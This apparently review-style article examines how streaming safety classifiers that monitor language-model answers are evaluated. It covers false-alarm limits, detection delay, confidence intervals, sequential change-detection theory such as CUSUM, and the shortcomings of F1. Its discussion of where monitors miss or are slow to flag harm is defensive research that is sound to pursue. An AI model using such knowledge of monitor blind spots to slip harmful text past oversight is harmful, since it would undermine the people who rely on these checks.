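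The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged at most 5%, and then at most 1%, of 1,703 safe answers. A direct count allows 85 and 17 flagged answers, while the finite-sample rule would allow 84 and 16, so the correction makes little difference with this many safe answers. They then tested the classifiers on the 813 harmful answers in response_loc, counting all detections and also those exactly at the marked sentence.

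| Limit | Measure | Qwen3Guard, streaming | SingProbe | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Detected | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| 5% | Exact hits | 77.1% | 61.5% | 75.6% |
| 5% | Median delay, tokens | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 5% | Safe BeaverTails answers flagged | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| 1% | Detected | 61.0% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| 1% | Exact hits | 43.3% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| 1% | Median delay, tokens | 17 | 12 | 8.3 |
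| 1% | Safe BeaverTails answers flagged | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

The ToRA figures are means over three training runs, and the other two classifiers are the versions their developers released.

When the false-alarm limit was lowered from 5% to 1%, Qwen3Guard's detection rate fell by 23.7 percentage points, or about 190 of the 813 answers, and its median delay rose from 7 tokens to 17. If the medians cover only detected answers, the actual slowdown is larger, because the 1% median leaves out the answers that the classifier no longer catches.

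ToRA and Qwen3Guard detect about the same number of answers at both limits. At 1%, Qwen3Guard detects slightly more, but ToRA is faster and hits the marked sentence more often. Some of this difference may come from Qwen3Guard's two-token rule, since ToRA flags on a single token. Matching the SFPR makes this a fair comparison of the two systems as people would run them, but it doesn't show which model produces better scores. To find that out, the evaluator would have to run each model under both rules, with a new threshold for each combination.

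The last row for each limit shows false-alarm rates on safe answers that differ from the calibration set. With the limit set to 5%, Qwen3Guard and ToRA flagged more than 8% of held-out safe answers from BeaverTails, while SingProbe flagged 4.8%. The calibration set combined seven datasets, including BeaverTails, so a classifier can meet the limit across all seven and still exceed it on one of them.

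This also makes SingProbe's deficit harder to interpret. At the 5% limit, its detection rate is 11.8 percentage points lower than ToRA's, but on BeaverTails it also interrupts far fewer safe answers. If an application chose at random between ToRA's two thresholds for each answer, in proportions that lowered ToRA's SFPR on BeaverTails to SingProbe's 4.8%, ToRA would detect about 70.6% of the harmful answers, compared with SingProbe's 71.8%. A single intermediate threshold would probably do better than this random mixture, so ToRA may still be ahead, but the published results don't show a clear lead when the two are compared at the same SFPR on BeaverTails.

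Zibakhsh and colleagues also found that SingProbe separated harmful answers from safe ones better than Qwen3Guard and ToRA on SingStreamBench, a set of 210 answers. Its AUC, the chance that a random harmful answer scores higher than a random safe one, was 98.6%, compared with 94.5% for Qwen3Guard and 92.8% for ToRA. They point out that the language model that annotated this benchmark also annotated SingProbe's training data, which may favour SingProbe. ToRA has a similar advantage on response_loc, which the Qwen team made, because ToRA learned where harm begins from Qwen3Guard's flags.

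Comparing only detection rates at the same false-alarm limit can favor a slower classifier. At the 5% limit, a pilot version of ToRA, trained once and without Qwen3Guard's onset labels, detected 85.0% of the harmful answers, slightly more than the final version's 83.6%. But its median delay was 25 tokens, compared with 5 for the final version.

ToRA still needed labels partway through the answer. With labels only at the end of each training answer, it detected 19.9% of harmful answers at the 5% false-alarm limit. Adding labels at 128 positions per answer raised this to 83.5%. This is probably because a classifier trained only on endings gives erratic scores to prefixes. Many safe answers then reach a high score at some point, and the evaluator has to raise the threshold so far that most harmful answers stay below it.

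### How large a difference has to be

On XSTest, Yu and colleagues report a Det@2 of 92.3% for SentGuard and 89.7% for streaming Qwen3Guard, or 72 and 70 of the 78 harmful answers. SentGuard also has a higher SFPR, because it flagged 17 safe answers and Qwen3Guard flagged 14. These differences of two or three answers are too small to justify choosing one classifier over the other.

A confidence interval makes the uncertainty visible. For a share $\hat p$ out of $n$ answers, the Wilson interval works well even when the share is near 0% or 100%:

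$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. It gives 84% to 96% for SentGuard and 81% to 95% for Qwen3Guard. On WildGuardTest, with 284 harmful answers, SentGuard's 88.7% has an interval from 84% to 92%. Its lead of 36 points over streaming Qwen3Guard there is far too large for chance to explain.

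Overlapping intervals don't prove that two classifiers are equally good, though. Both judged the same answers, and most of those answers are either easy for both or hard for both. Only answers that exactly one of them catches provide information about which is better. Let $b$ be the number that only the first classifier catches within $k$ steps, and $c$ the number that only the second catches. The difference in detection is $(b-c)/n$, and its approximate 95% interval is

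$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This formula is unreliable when $b + c$ is small. An exact test instead gives the probability that $b + c$ tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as $b$ and $c$ do. In the XSTest case, the most favourable split for SentGuard is $b = 2$ and $c = 0$. Two tosses land on the same side half the time, so this test can't establish a difference.

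On BeaverTails, SentGuard catches 1,447 of 1,733 harmful answers within two steps, and WildGuard catches 1,430. The gap of 17 is very unlikely to be due to chance if the classifiers disagree on 27 answers, but chance could explain it if they disagree on 77. The published percentages would be the same in both cases, so researchers should release the first flag for every answer so that others can do the paired comparison.

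Evaluators should also check that every classifier judged the same answers. On WildGuardTest, GPT-5.5's percentages convert to whole numbers of answers if the total is 274 harmful answers, and Gemini's do if the total is 272 or 136, but neither set fits the full 284. Perhaps the companies' own filters blocked some requests. The missing answers might be among the most harmful, and a paired comparison would have to exclude them for every classifier.

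Suppose two classifiers disagree on 10% of harmful answers. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points needs to test them on about 310 harmful answers. For a difference of two points, the evaluator needs nearly 2,000.

These intervals treat the threshold as fixed, although it also comes from a sample. In the test by Zibakhsh and colleagues, the 1% limit corresponds to 17 of the 1,703 safe answers, and the true SFPR could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%. Between the two limits, Qwen3Guard's detection changes by about six points for each point of SFPR, so a half-point error in SFPR could shift detection by three points, twice the gap between Qwen3Guard and ToRA at the 1% limit.

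The bootstrap can account for both sources of error. The evaluator draws a new calibration set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, and resets every classifier's threshold on it. The evaluator then redraws the test answers in the same way and recomputes the difference between the classifiers. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Every classifier has to get the same redrawn answers in each repetition. Answers to the same request aren't independent, so they should be redrawn as a group.

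The bootstrap does not account for differences between training runs. Across ToRA's three runs, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 0.6 points at the 5% false-alarm limit and 1.6 points at the 1% limit. Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard only once, so its variation between runs is unknown.

An evaluator could also set a separate threshold for each benchmark instead of one for all of them. This would show which classifier ranks the answers in each benchmark best, but it would exaggerate how well a deployed classifier works, because an application has no label showing which benchmark a user's request resembles. Lenin and colleagues estimate that tuning thresholds per benchmark adds about three points to the average F1.

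They used one decision rule for all six of their English benchmarks, but they chose its two thresholds on the same answers they reported results for. To measure how much this raised their scores, they split every benchmark in half, chose the thresholds on one half and scored the other. The average F1 was 83.3%, compared with 83.6% on the full set. The effect is small because they fitted only two numbers to 12,347 answers. If they had chosen separate thresholds for a benchmark like XSTest, a few answers could have decided the result.

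The evaluator should therefore give each classifier one threshold, set on a mixture of safe answers that resembles the application's traffic. Even classifiers from the same developer will usually need different thresholds. Lenin and colleagues give this advice for their two models, because the English model produces more missed harmful answers than false alarms, and the multilingual model does the opposite.

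## Why fewer false alarms mean later detection

When Zibakhsh and colleagues lowered the false-alarm limit from 5% to 1%, all three classifiers they compared took longer to flag harm. The theory of sequential detection predicts this. Statisticians developed the theory for jobs such as quality control, where measurements arrive one at a time and an inspector decides after each whether to raise an alarm. Under a stricter false-alarm limit, a detector needs more evidence before it raises an alarm, and collecting that evidence usually takes more steps.

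### Evidence at each step

Suppose a simple classifier marks each sentence of an answer as suspicious or not. It marks 70% of harmful sentences and 10% of safe ones. A mark is therefore seven times as likely if the sentence is harmful, and the absence of a mark is a third as likely (30% against 90%). The log-likelihood ratio turns these ratios into amounts of evidence:

$$z_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{harmful}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{safe}}(x_t)}$$

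Here $x_t$ is what the classifier observes at step $t$, and the logarithm is natural. A mark adds 1.95 and its absence subtracts 1.10. If the steps are independent, the evidence adds up, so two marks in a row give 3.89.

$D$ is the mean evidence per step after the onset. In this example it is 0.7 × 1.95 − 0.3 × 1.10, or about 1.03. On safe text the mean is −0.79, so the sum tends to fall. Statisticians call $D$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) describes it as the fastest rate at which evidence can accumulate in a test of this kind.

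For now, assume that an answer is either harmful from the first step or safe throughout. Let $M_t$ be the product of the ratios up to step $t$, which equals $e$ raised to the summed evidence. On safe text, the average ratio at each step is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 1, so $M_t$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays a fair game.

Suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20 dollars. The chance of getting there can't be more than 1 in 20, because otherwise the average payout would exceed the one dollar the gambler started with. The same argument works for any limit $\alpha$:

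$$P\left(M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at any step} \,\middle|\, \text{safe}\right) \le \alpha$$

If the classifier flags an answer when its summed evidence reaches $\log(1/\alpha)$, its SFPR is at most $\alpha$, however long the answers are. This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once. The threshold therefore already allows for the extra checks in a long answer.

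On harmful text, the sum rises by $D$ per step on average, so the flag comes after about

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

steps. This count includes the onset step, so it is one higher than a detection delay measured from the onset. The next table uses $D = 1$.

| False-alarm limit | Evidence needed | Mean steps to the flag | Chance of standing above the threshold at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 64% |
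| 1% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 6.9 | 15% |

The delay grows slowly as the false-alarm limit gets stricter. Going from 5% to 0.1% cuts the allowed false alarms by a factor of 50 but makes the delay only 2.3 times as long. A better classifier shortens the delay at every limit, and doubling $D$, the mean evidence per step, halves it. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) traces this relationship to Abraham Wald, whose bounds on the expected stopping time are inversely proportional to $D$.

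The last column of the table assumes that the evidence at each step has a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 2. (The variance has to be twice the mean, or $M_t$ wouldn't average 1 on safe text.) After four steps, the sum has mean 4 and variance 8, and the column gives the chance that the sum is above each threshold. The classifier catches at least this share of harmful answers within four steps, and can catch more because the sum sometimes crosses the threshold earlier and then falls back.

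The formula slightly underestimates the mean delay, because the last step usually carries the sum past the threshold. In the example with suspicious marks, the 5% limit sets the threshold at 3.0, but two marks in a row bring the sum to 3.89. The mean delay is nearly four steps, while the formula gives 2.9. The overshoot also makes the threshold stricter than necessary, so the true false-alarm chance is only about 2%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to lower the threshold without breaking the limit when the stream has a known maximum length. Setting the threshold using real safe answers also avoids most of this excess strictness.

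### When the harm can start anywhere

The plain sum is slow to detect harm that follows safe text. After 20 safe sentences, the sum in the example would be about −16, and it would take about 15 harmful sentences just to bring it back to zero.

E. S. Page solved this in 1954 with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t)$$

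The classifier flags the answer when $C_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. In the next example, $h = 3.0$ and the harm starts at step 6.

| Step | Text | Marked? | Evidence | Plain sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | no | −1.10 | −1.10 | 0 |
| 2 | safe | no | −1.10 | −2.20 | 0 |
| 3 | safe | no | −1.10 | −3.30 | 0 |
| 4 | safe | yes | +1.95 | −1.35 | 1.95 |
| 5 | safe | no | −1.10 | −2.45 | 0.85 |
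| 6 | harmful | yes | +1.95 | −0.50 | 2.79 |
| 7 | harmful | yes | +1.95 | 1.44 | 4.74, flag |
| 8 | harmful | yes | +1.95 | 3.39, flag | |

CUSUM flags the answer one step before the plain sum does. After a longer safe opening, its lead would be much larger.

But each reset gives the classifier another chance to raise a false alarm. Ville's inequality no longer limits the overall false-alarm probability, and CUSUM will flag any safe stream that goes on long enough. Theorists therefore usually require the mean time to a false alarm, the average number of safe steps before the classifier flags something, to be at least $\gamma$. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that a false-alarm probability isn't well defined if the onset is a fixed but unknown time. With a threshold of $\log \gamma$, CUSUM runs for at least $\gamma$ safe steps on average.

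The delay also needs a definition that works when the onset is unknown. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, explains that no rule has the shortest mean delay for every onset. In 1971, Lorden proposed judging each rule by its worst case, the mean delay for the least favourable onset and the least favourable text before it. CUSUM's worst case occurs when its sum is zero just before the harm starts. Lorden showed that when $\gamma$ is large, no rule can have a worst-case delay much below $\log(\gamma)/D$, and that CUSUM comes close to this limit. According to the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion.

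### From mean time to a rate per answer

The SFPR can be high even when the mean time between false alarms is long. The time to a false alarm has a roughly exponential distribution, so the chance of a false alarm within $n$ steps is about $1 - e^{-n/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the mean. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applies this to hospital patients after a heart attack. With a mean of 180 measurements between false alarms, 28% of patients whose potassium level never changed would set off an alarm within 60 measurements. Reducing this to 5% would require a mean of about 1,200.

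*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how quickly detectors notice when a language model starts making things up. The main results use a mean of 100 tokens between false alarms, or a 1% rate per token. But the average answer has about 120 tokens, so if false alarms were equally likely at every token, about 70% of answers without hallucinations would get at least one. Limiting this to 1% of answers would require a mean of roughly 12,000 tokens between false alarms.

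For CUSUM, an evaluator can also bound the SFPR directly. The sum can reach $h$ within $n$ steps only if the evidence added up from at least one of the $n$ possible starting points reaches $h$. On safe text, each starting point has at most an $e^{-h}$ chance of this, so the chance that any of them reaches $h$ is at most $n e^{-h}$. A threshold of $\log(n/\alpha)$ therefore keeps the SFPR at or below $\alpha$. The next table shows roughly how many harmful steps pass before the flag, again with $D = 1$.

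| False-alarm limit | Harm can start only at step 1 | Unknown onset, up to 16 steps | Unknown onset, up to 160 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 7.4 | 9.7 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 9.7 | 12.0 |

Not knowing the onset adds $\log(n)/D$ steps to the delay. Lowering the false-alarm limit from 5% to 1% adds 1.6 steps in every column, which multiplies the delay by 1.54 in the first column but by only 1.20 in the last, where the delay was already longer.

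An application doesn't know in advance how long an answer will be. *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) deals with this by raising the CUSUM threshold with the logarithm of the time so far. It limits the probability of a false alarm before the stream ends, which is much closer to the SFPR than the mean time to a false alarm is. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) measures speed by the delay that a detector exceeds only with a chosen small probability. For a classifier, this could be the number of steps within which it flags 90% of harmful answers.

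### Detection within a fixed window

All the delay formulas above score a flag two steps late as better than one twenty steps late. An evaluator who measures detection within $k$ steps only checks whether the flag came in time. The theory has a separate branch for this goal.

Moustakides (2014), in *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test*, credits the idea to Tomasz Bojdecki, who in 1979 looked for the rule most likely to stop within $M$ steps of the onset, before or after it, so a slightly early flag counted as a success. Bojdecki set no separate limit on false alarms and solved only the case $M = 0$, in which the detector must stop exactly at the onset.

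The solution is a rule that Walter Shewhart introduced for factory control charts. It raises an alarm if the evidence from the latest step alone is above a threshold. Moshe Pollak and Abba Krieger later proved that the Shewhart rule is also optimal when the onset is unknown but not random and there is a limit on the mean time to a false alarm. Moustakides extended the result to Lorden's worst case.

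Ignoring earlier evidence can be optimal if the steps are independent and only a flag at the onset counts, because earlier observations then provide no information about whether the harm began at this step. The Shewhart rule also works well when the change is very large. In an example from Moustakides, the average measurement jumps by 6.2 standard deviations. The Shewhart rule and CUSUM are then identical for any mean time to a false alarm up to 1,000 steps, and even in the worst case they detect the change in only 1.001 steps on average.

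For windows longer than one step, Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, found a rule that combines evidence from the last $k$ steps. It adds up the likelihood ratios for every onset that would still be inside the window. With $k = 2$ and a ratio of $\ell_t$ at step $t$, the total is

$$R_t = \ell_t + \ell_{t-1}\,\ell_t$$

In the example with suspicious marks, $R_t$ is 7 + 49 = 56 for a mark that follows another mark and about 9.3 for a mark that follows an unmarked sentence. The exact optimal threshold for $R_t$ depends on the recent evidence, because it may be worth waiting when the evidence is already strong. Tajer and Heydari prove this for an average over possible onsets. For the worst case, they show that a constant threshold is nearly optimal if the false-alarm limit is strict and the window is long compared with $\log(\gamma)/D$.

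Tajer and Heydari's success criterion is close to onset-based detection within $k$, but it counts only streams that the detector hasn't flagged before the onset. In the earlier test of ten harmful answers, the classifier flagged seven promptly and two prematurely, so onset-based detection within two steps was 70%. Their criterion excludes the two premature flags, which raises the rate to 7/8, or 88%. Anyone comparing a measured rate with the theory has to account for this difference.

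Engineers who monitor drinking water face a similar problem, because a brief contamination may be over before the alarm comes. *Sequential Detection of Transient Changes* (Nikiforov, Fillatre and Guépié, 2012) counts any detection after the signal has disappeared as a miss. It minimises the worst-case chance of a miss while limiting false alarms over a given period, using a CUSUM restricted to a limited number of recent steps. *Detecting a Suddenly Arriving Dynamic Profile* (Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov, 2017) arrives at a finite moving average test, which adds up the evidence from a fixed number of recent steps. A classifier that averages its last three scores uses a rule of the same form.

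Limiting false alarms over a period matches the SFPR well, since an answer is a finite period. But this branch of the theory counts late flags as misses, even though a late flag on an answer is still useful because the application can stop the rest of the harmful text.

### How well the theory fits text

The formulas assume that the detector uses the true likelihood ratios and that each step provides independent evidence, but neither assumption holds for a real classifier.

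Itkin's study used 2,700 answers, 943 of which contained a hallucination, and took 33 measurements for each token. The estimated $D$ was 3.5, which puts the minimum delay at $\log(100)/3.5$, or about 1.3 tokens. The best detector took 11.5 tokens on average, counting only the 24% of hallucinations it caught.

Part of the gap arises because the detector compresses the 33 measurements into a single score, which keeps only some of the evidence. Itkin estimates that the score provides 0.78 units per token, which would give a delay of 5.9 tokens. The scores of neighbouring tokens are also strongly correlated (0.94), so each new token adds less evidence than the formula assumes. But the standard correction for correlation predicts a delay of 126 tokens, about ten times too long. Depending on the assumptions, the theory predicts a delay of anywhere from 1.3 to 126 tokens, while the actual delay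 is 11.5. These figures come from one dataset, but they are a good reason not to use the formulas to predict a classifier's delay in tokens.

Correlation between steps also affects the false-alarm guarantee. Ville's inequality still applies to dependent steps if each step's ratio is calibrated given all the earlier text. Calibrating the ratio only on average over many safe answers isn't enough. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026), which describes a monitor for a language model's reasoning, acknowledges that its calibration holds only on average and that the CUSUM resets weaken the guarantee further. The evaluator therefore still has to measure the SFPR on complete safe answers.

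The theory also assumes that evidence keeps arriving after the onset, but in text, one sentence may contain all the harm. Suppose a sentence adds 4 units of evidence and the rest of the answer adds none. At a 5% false-alarm limit, which requires 3.0 units, the classifier flags the answer immediately. At a 1% limit, which requires 4.6 units, it never flags the answer, so the stricter limit causes a miss rather than a delay.

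In the comparison by Zibakhsh and colleagues, lowering the false-alarm limit from 5% to 1% increased streaming Qwen3Guard's median delay by a factor of 2.4 and sharply reduced its detection rate. The median delay of the other two classifiers grew by a factor of about 1.7. The theory predicts a factor of about 1.5, or less if the onset is unknown. Qwen3Guard's two-token rule may explain some of the difference, since high scores are less likely to come in pairs when the threshold is higher. The theory also predicts the mean delay, while these figures are medians.

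Differences between the answers are another likely cause. ToRA's median peak score rises from 0.002 before the harmful passage to 0.984 after it begins. If the scores were accurate probabilities, this would be a gain of about 10 units of evidence, enough even for a 0.1% false-alarm limit. Yet ToRA misses about 40% of harmful answers at the 1% limit. The typical harmful answer seems to contain plenty of evidence, while a large minority contains very little, so the average $D$ describes neither group well.

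### Simple thresholds against sequential tests

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found that a rule that tracks evidence over an answer had little advantage over one fixed threshold on the score, although such a rule should do better if evidence accumulates.

The comparison applied four rules to the same scores. Two used a single threshold, and two were versions of a sequential test called e-valuator. One threshold kept the false-alarm rate within the limit $\alpha$ on average over possible calibration sets, and the other did so with high probability. E-valuator estimates the likelihood ratio of the whole score history, using a separately trained model for each step. Its "anytime" version stops when the ratio reaches $1/\alpha$, as in Ville's inequality. Its "PAC" version sets the stopping point using held-out safe examples.

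| Test | Source of the scores | Which rule detected most | Which rules flagged earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to maths problems | a model that grades each step | e-valuator, anytime version, at strict limits | single thresholds |
| FineHarm answers | Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor | single thresholds | single thresholds |
| Conversations with people trying to provoke harmful answers | Llama Guard | e-valuator, PAC version | single thresholds |

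On the maths problems, the anytime version exceeded the 5% and 10% false-alarm limits when the solutions came from Mistral 7B, a small language model, so its higher detection rate there is not fair evidence that it is better. Ville's inequality holds for the true likelihood ratio, but e-valuator estimates the ratio from data, so the limit can be exceeded.

The delay results also need care. Schirmer and colleagues measure delay as the average share of a sequence that the monitor reads before a correct alarm, leaving out misses, so a rule that catches additional difficult cases late will look slower than one that misses them. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) reports the detection rate and the delay separately for this reason. Leaving out misses could explain some of e-valuator's longer delays on the maths problems and the conversations. It is a less likely explanation on FineHarm,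 where the single thresholds detected more harmful answers and flagged them earlier. However, the FineHarm delays count from the start of the answer, so an early flag could be premature.

Simple thresholds probably do well because the classifier's score already summarises the whole prefix. Suppose that the score $p_t$ is an accurate probability that the answer is harmful, and that a share $\pi$ of all answers are harmful. Then

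$$M_t = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If 10% of answers are harmful, stopping at $M_t = 20$ means flagging an answer once its score reaches 0.69, and stopping at $M_t = 100$ means waiting until it reaches 0.92. So a fixed threshold on an accurate score is already a sequential test. The bound that Einbinder and colleagues prove for their forecaster is the same inequality written in terms of probabilities. Adding up scores that each cover the whole prefix would count the same evidence several times.

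Itkin's results also suggest that the quality of the score matters more than the rule applied to it. The delay fell from 30.8 tokens for a simple linear detector to 11.5 for the best one. Scoring individual tokens better accounted for 12.9 tokens of this reduction, and accumulating the scores with CUSUM accounted for 4.5. The remaining 1.9 tokens, from letting the detector use earlier text, were within the margin of error.

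## What single-number scores hide

Papers about safety classifiers usually rank them by F1, which ignores when a classifier raises a flag. F1 computed from finished answers also leaves out every false alarm that the classifier would have raised partway through an answer and withdrawn by the end.

### Similar F1, different behaviour in a stream

Yu and colleagues tested each classifier on StreamSafe both with complete answers and with the same answers shown one chunk at a time.

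| Classifier | F1, finished answers | F1, flag at any step | Det@2 | SFPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 89–95% | 31% | 7% |
| WildGuard | 95.4% | 74–77% | 62% | 45% |
| Qwen3Guard, finished-answer | 95.3% | 75–77% | 52% | 45% |
| SentGuard | 98.7% | 97% | 90% | 5% |

(The third column is a calculation from the SFPR and Det@6. It gives a range because a classifier may catch more harmful answers after step 6.)

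GPT-5.5, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard score within half a point of each other on finished answers, but those scores hide large differences in how they perform in a stream. GPT-5.5 interrupts about one in 14 safe answers, while the other two interrupt nearly half. However, WildGuard catches twice as many harmful answers as GPT-5.5 within two chunks.

The gap arises because F1 on finished answers uses only the last verdict. StreamSafe's answers include the language model's reasoning, which may discuss a harmful request before refusing it. In this invented example, a user asks how to steal a car, and the threshold is 0.5.

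| Step | New text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The user wants to take a car that isn't theirs." | 0.41 |
| 2 | "That would mean getting past the lock and the alarm," | 0.74 |
| 3 | "which is theft." | 0.52 |
| 4 | "So the right reply is a refusal." | 0.18 |
| 5 | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | 0.04 |

The classifier scores the finished answer 0.04 and correctly lets it through. But during streaming it flags step 2, so the application stops the answer before the user sees the refusal.

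Qwen3Guard's results look similar. By the same calculation used earlier for WildGuard, Qwen3Guard flagged at least 37% of the safe answers partway through and cleared them by the end.

Repeated checks also catch more of the harmful answers, so F1 on finished answers can understate how well a classifier works in a stream. On BeaverTails, SentGuard's F1 is 81.2%, behind Qwen3Guard (84.3%), WildGuard (83.8%) and GPT-5.5 (81.8%). But in the stream, SentGuard catches more harmful answers within two chunks than any of the other three and interrupts far fewer safe ones.

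SentGuard flagged 93% of the harmful BeaverTails answers by the sixth chunk. Its F1 and SFPR together imply that it called at most 72% of the complete harmful answers unsafe. It therefore flagged at least a fifth of the harmful answers partway through but did not call them unsafe at the end. Part of this difference may come from the scoring. Yu and colleagues also define a looser rule that treats "uncertain" as safe, and they state only that their streaming tests mainly use the strict rule. In a live stream, the first flag would have stopped these answers anyway.

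Averaging F1 over benchmarks still hides differences in SFPR. Across all five benchmarks, the mean F1 on finished answers is 88.3% for WildGuard, 88.5% for Qwen3Guard and 88.7% for SentGuard, but their mean SFPRs are 22%, 19% and 7%.

An evaluator can fix part of the problem by computing F1 from the streaming verdict, so that a flag at any step counts. Kavumba et al. and Lenin et al. both do this. In the StreamSafe table, the resulting F1 scores of WildGuard and Qwen3Guard differ from GPT-5.5's by at least 12 points. But GPT-5.5 would get the same F1 if all its correct flags came on the last chunk.

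### F1 without any safe answers

On response_loc, Kavumba and colleagues report an F1 of 97.5% for their 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard, with a recall of 95.1%. Since this test set has no safe answers, precision is always 100%. With a recall of $R$,

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}$$

and a recall of 0.951 gives 0.975. The F1 is just the recall on a different scale, and it contains no information about false alarms. A classifier that flagged every answer at its first token would score 100%.

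F1 also makes differences in miss rate look smaller. When scores are high, F1 falls short of perfect by about half the miss rate. StreamGuard has over a third fewer misses than Qwen3Guard's streaming version, but its F1 is only 1.6 points higher.

Kavumba and colleagues trained several versions of StreamGuard and also tested them on the safe answers in XSTest. One version learns the risk of the worst sampled continuation instead of the average risk across continuations.

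| Classifier | F1 on response_loc | On time | Late | Missed | Safe XSTest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8 billion parameters | 97.5% | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Same, trained on the worst continuation | 98.1% | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Same, continuations from Qwen2.5 7B only | 95.9% | 85.9% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| StreamGuard, 0.3 billion parameters | 97.6% | 91.3% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 11.6% |
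| Qwen3Guard, streaming, strict | 95.9% | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

The smallest model does as well as the 8-billion-parameter model by F1 on response_loc, but it flags more than twice as many of the safe XSTest answers. Its average F1 is 75.3% on six benchmarks that, unlike response_loc, contain safe answers, compared with 81.9% for the larger model.

Ranking by this F1 would also favour the version trained on the worst continuation. That version catches more harm, and sooner, but it flags 50% more safe answers, and its average F1 on the six benchmarks falls to 79.0%. The researchers therefore kept the average-risk version as their default.

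The table also has two classifiers with the same F1 of 95.9% and nearly the same miss rate. The version of StreamGuard trained only on Qwen2.5 7B's continuations is late on 6.3% of the answers, compared with 2.2% for Qwen3Guard.

### Choosing a model by F1

A developer who picks the version with the highest F1 can choose one that is worse at catching harm partway through an answer. Lenin and colleagues describe such a choice. They trained a base classifier on their first corpus, then trained a copy of it further on their second to produce the corrective model. The classifier they released averages the two models' weights equally.

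In an earlier round of this work, they compared the equal average with the corrective model alone, using the same decision rule.

| Model | Onset recall | Average F1, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 47.6% | 81.0% |
| Corrective model alone | 72.6% | 76.3% |

The developer gives up about five points of onset recall for each point of F1 gained. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff and suggest that developers might give the corrective model a larger weight when early detection matters more.

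They don't define onset recall, which presumably measures how often the classifier flags a harmful answer at or soon after the onset. They also don't give false-alarm rates for the two models. If the corrective model flags more answers of every kind, some of its 25-point lead could disappear once both models run at the same SFPR. Still, the comparison shows that F1 and onset recall can rank two models in opposite orders, so F1 is a poor basis for choosing a streaming classifier.

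F1 can also hide which kind of error a classifier makes. The released classifier has nearly the same F1 on Aegis 2.0 (83.5%) and BeaverTails (83.0%). On Aegis 2.0 it flags 27.0% of the safe answers and misses 7.9% of the harmful ones. On BeaverTails it flags 18.3% and misses 19.4%. A company with traffic like Aegis 2.0 would mostly get complaints from users whose safe answers were flagged, while one with traffic like BeaverTails would miss more harmful text.

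Averaging over benchmarks also hides differences between them. Lenin's released classifier averages 83.63%, nearly tied with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model that classifies finished answers, which averages 83.57%. But Lenin's classifier is 11.2 points ahead on Safe-RLHF and 7.0 points behind on WildGuardTest, so the near-tie depends on the choice of benchmarks.

### Putting time into the score

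Researchers who look for signs of depression in social media posts have the same problem. Their systems read a user's posts in order and must decide as early as possible whether to flag the user. In 2016, Losada and Crestani proposed a score for this task that includes the delay, the early risk detection error (ERDE). It assigns a cost to each user, and the average over all users is the score, so lower is better:

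$$\text{ERDE}_o = \begin{cases} c_{fp} & \text{for a false alarm} \\ c_{fn} & \text{for a miss} \\ c_{tp}\cdot lc_o(k) & \text{for a correct flag after } k \text{ posts} \\ 0 & \text{for a correct pass} \end{cases}$$

$$lc_o(k) = 1-\frac{1}{1+e^{\,k-o}}$$

For a safety classifier, answers replace users and steps replace posts. The parameter $o$ works as a deadline. With $o = 5$, the penalty for a correct flag is 2% of $c_{tp}$ at step 1, 12% at step 3, 50% at step 5, 88% at step 7 and 99% at step 10.

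eRisk 2017, a competition on detecting depression from Reddit posts, used ERDE with deadlines of 5 and 50. The test data had 52 users with a stated diagnosis and 349 others. The competition set $c_{fn}$ and $c_{tp}$ to 1, so a very late detection was penalised as much as a miss. It set $c_{fp}$ to the share of diagnosed users, 52/401 or about 0.13.

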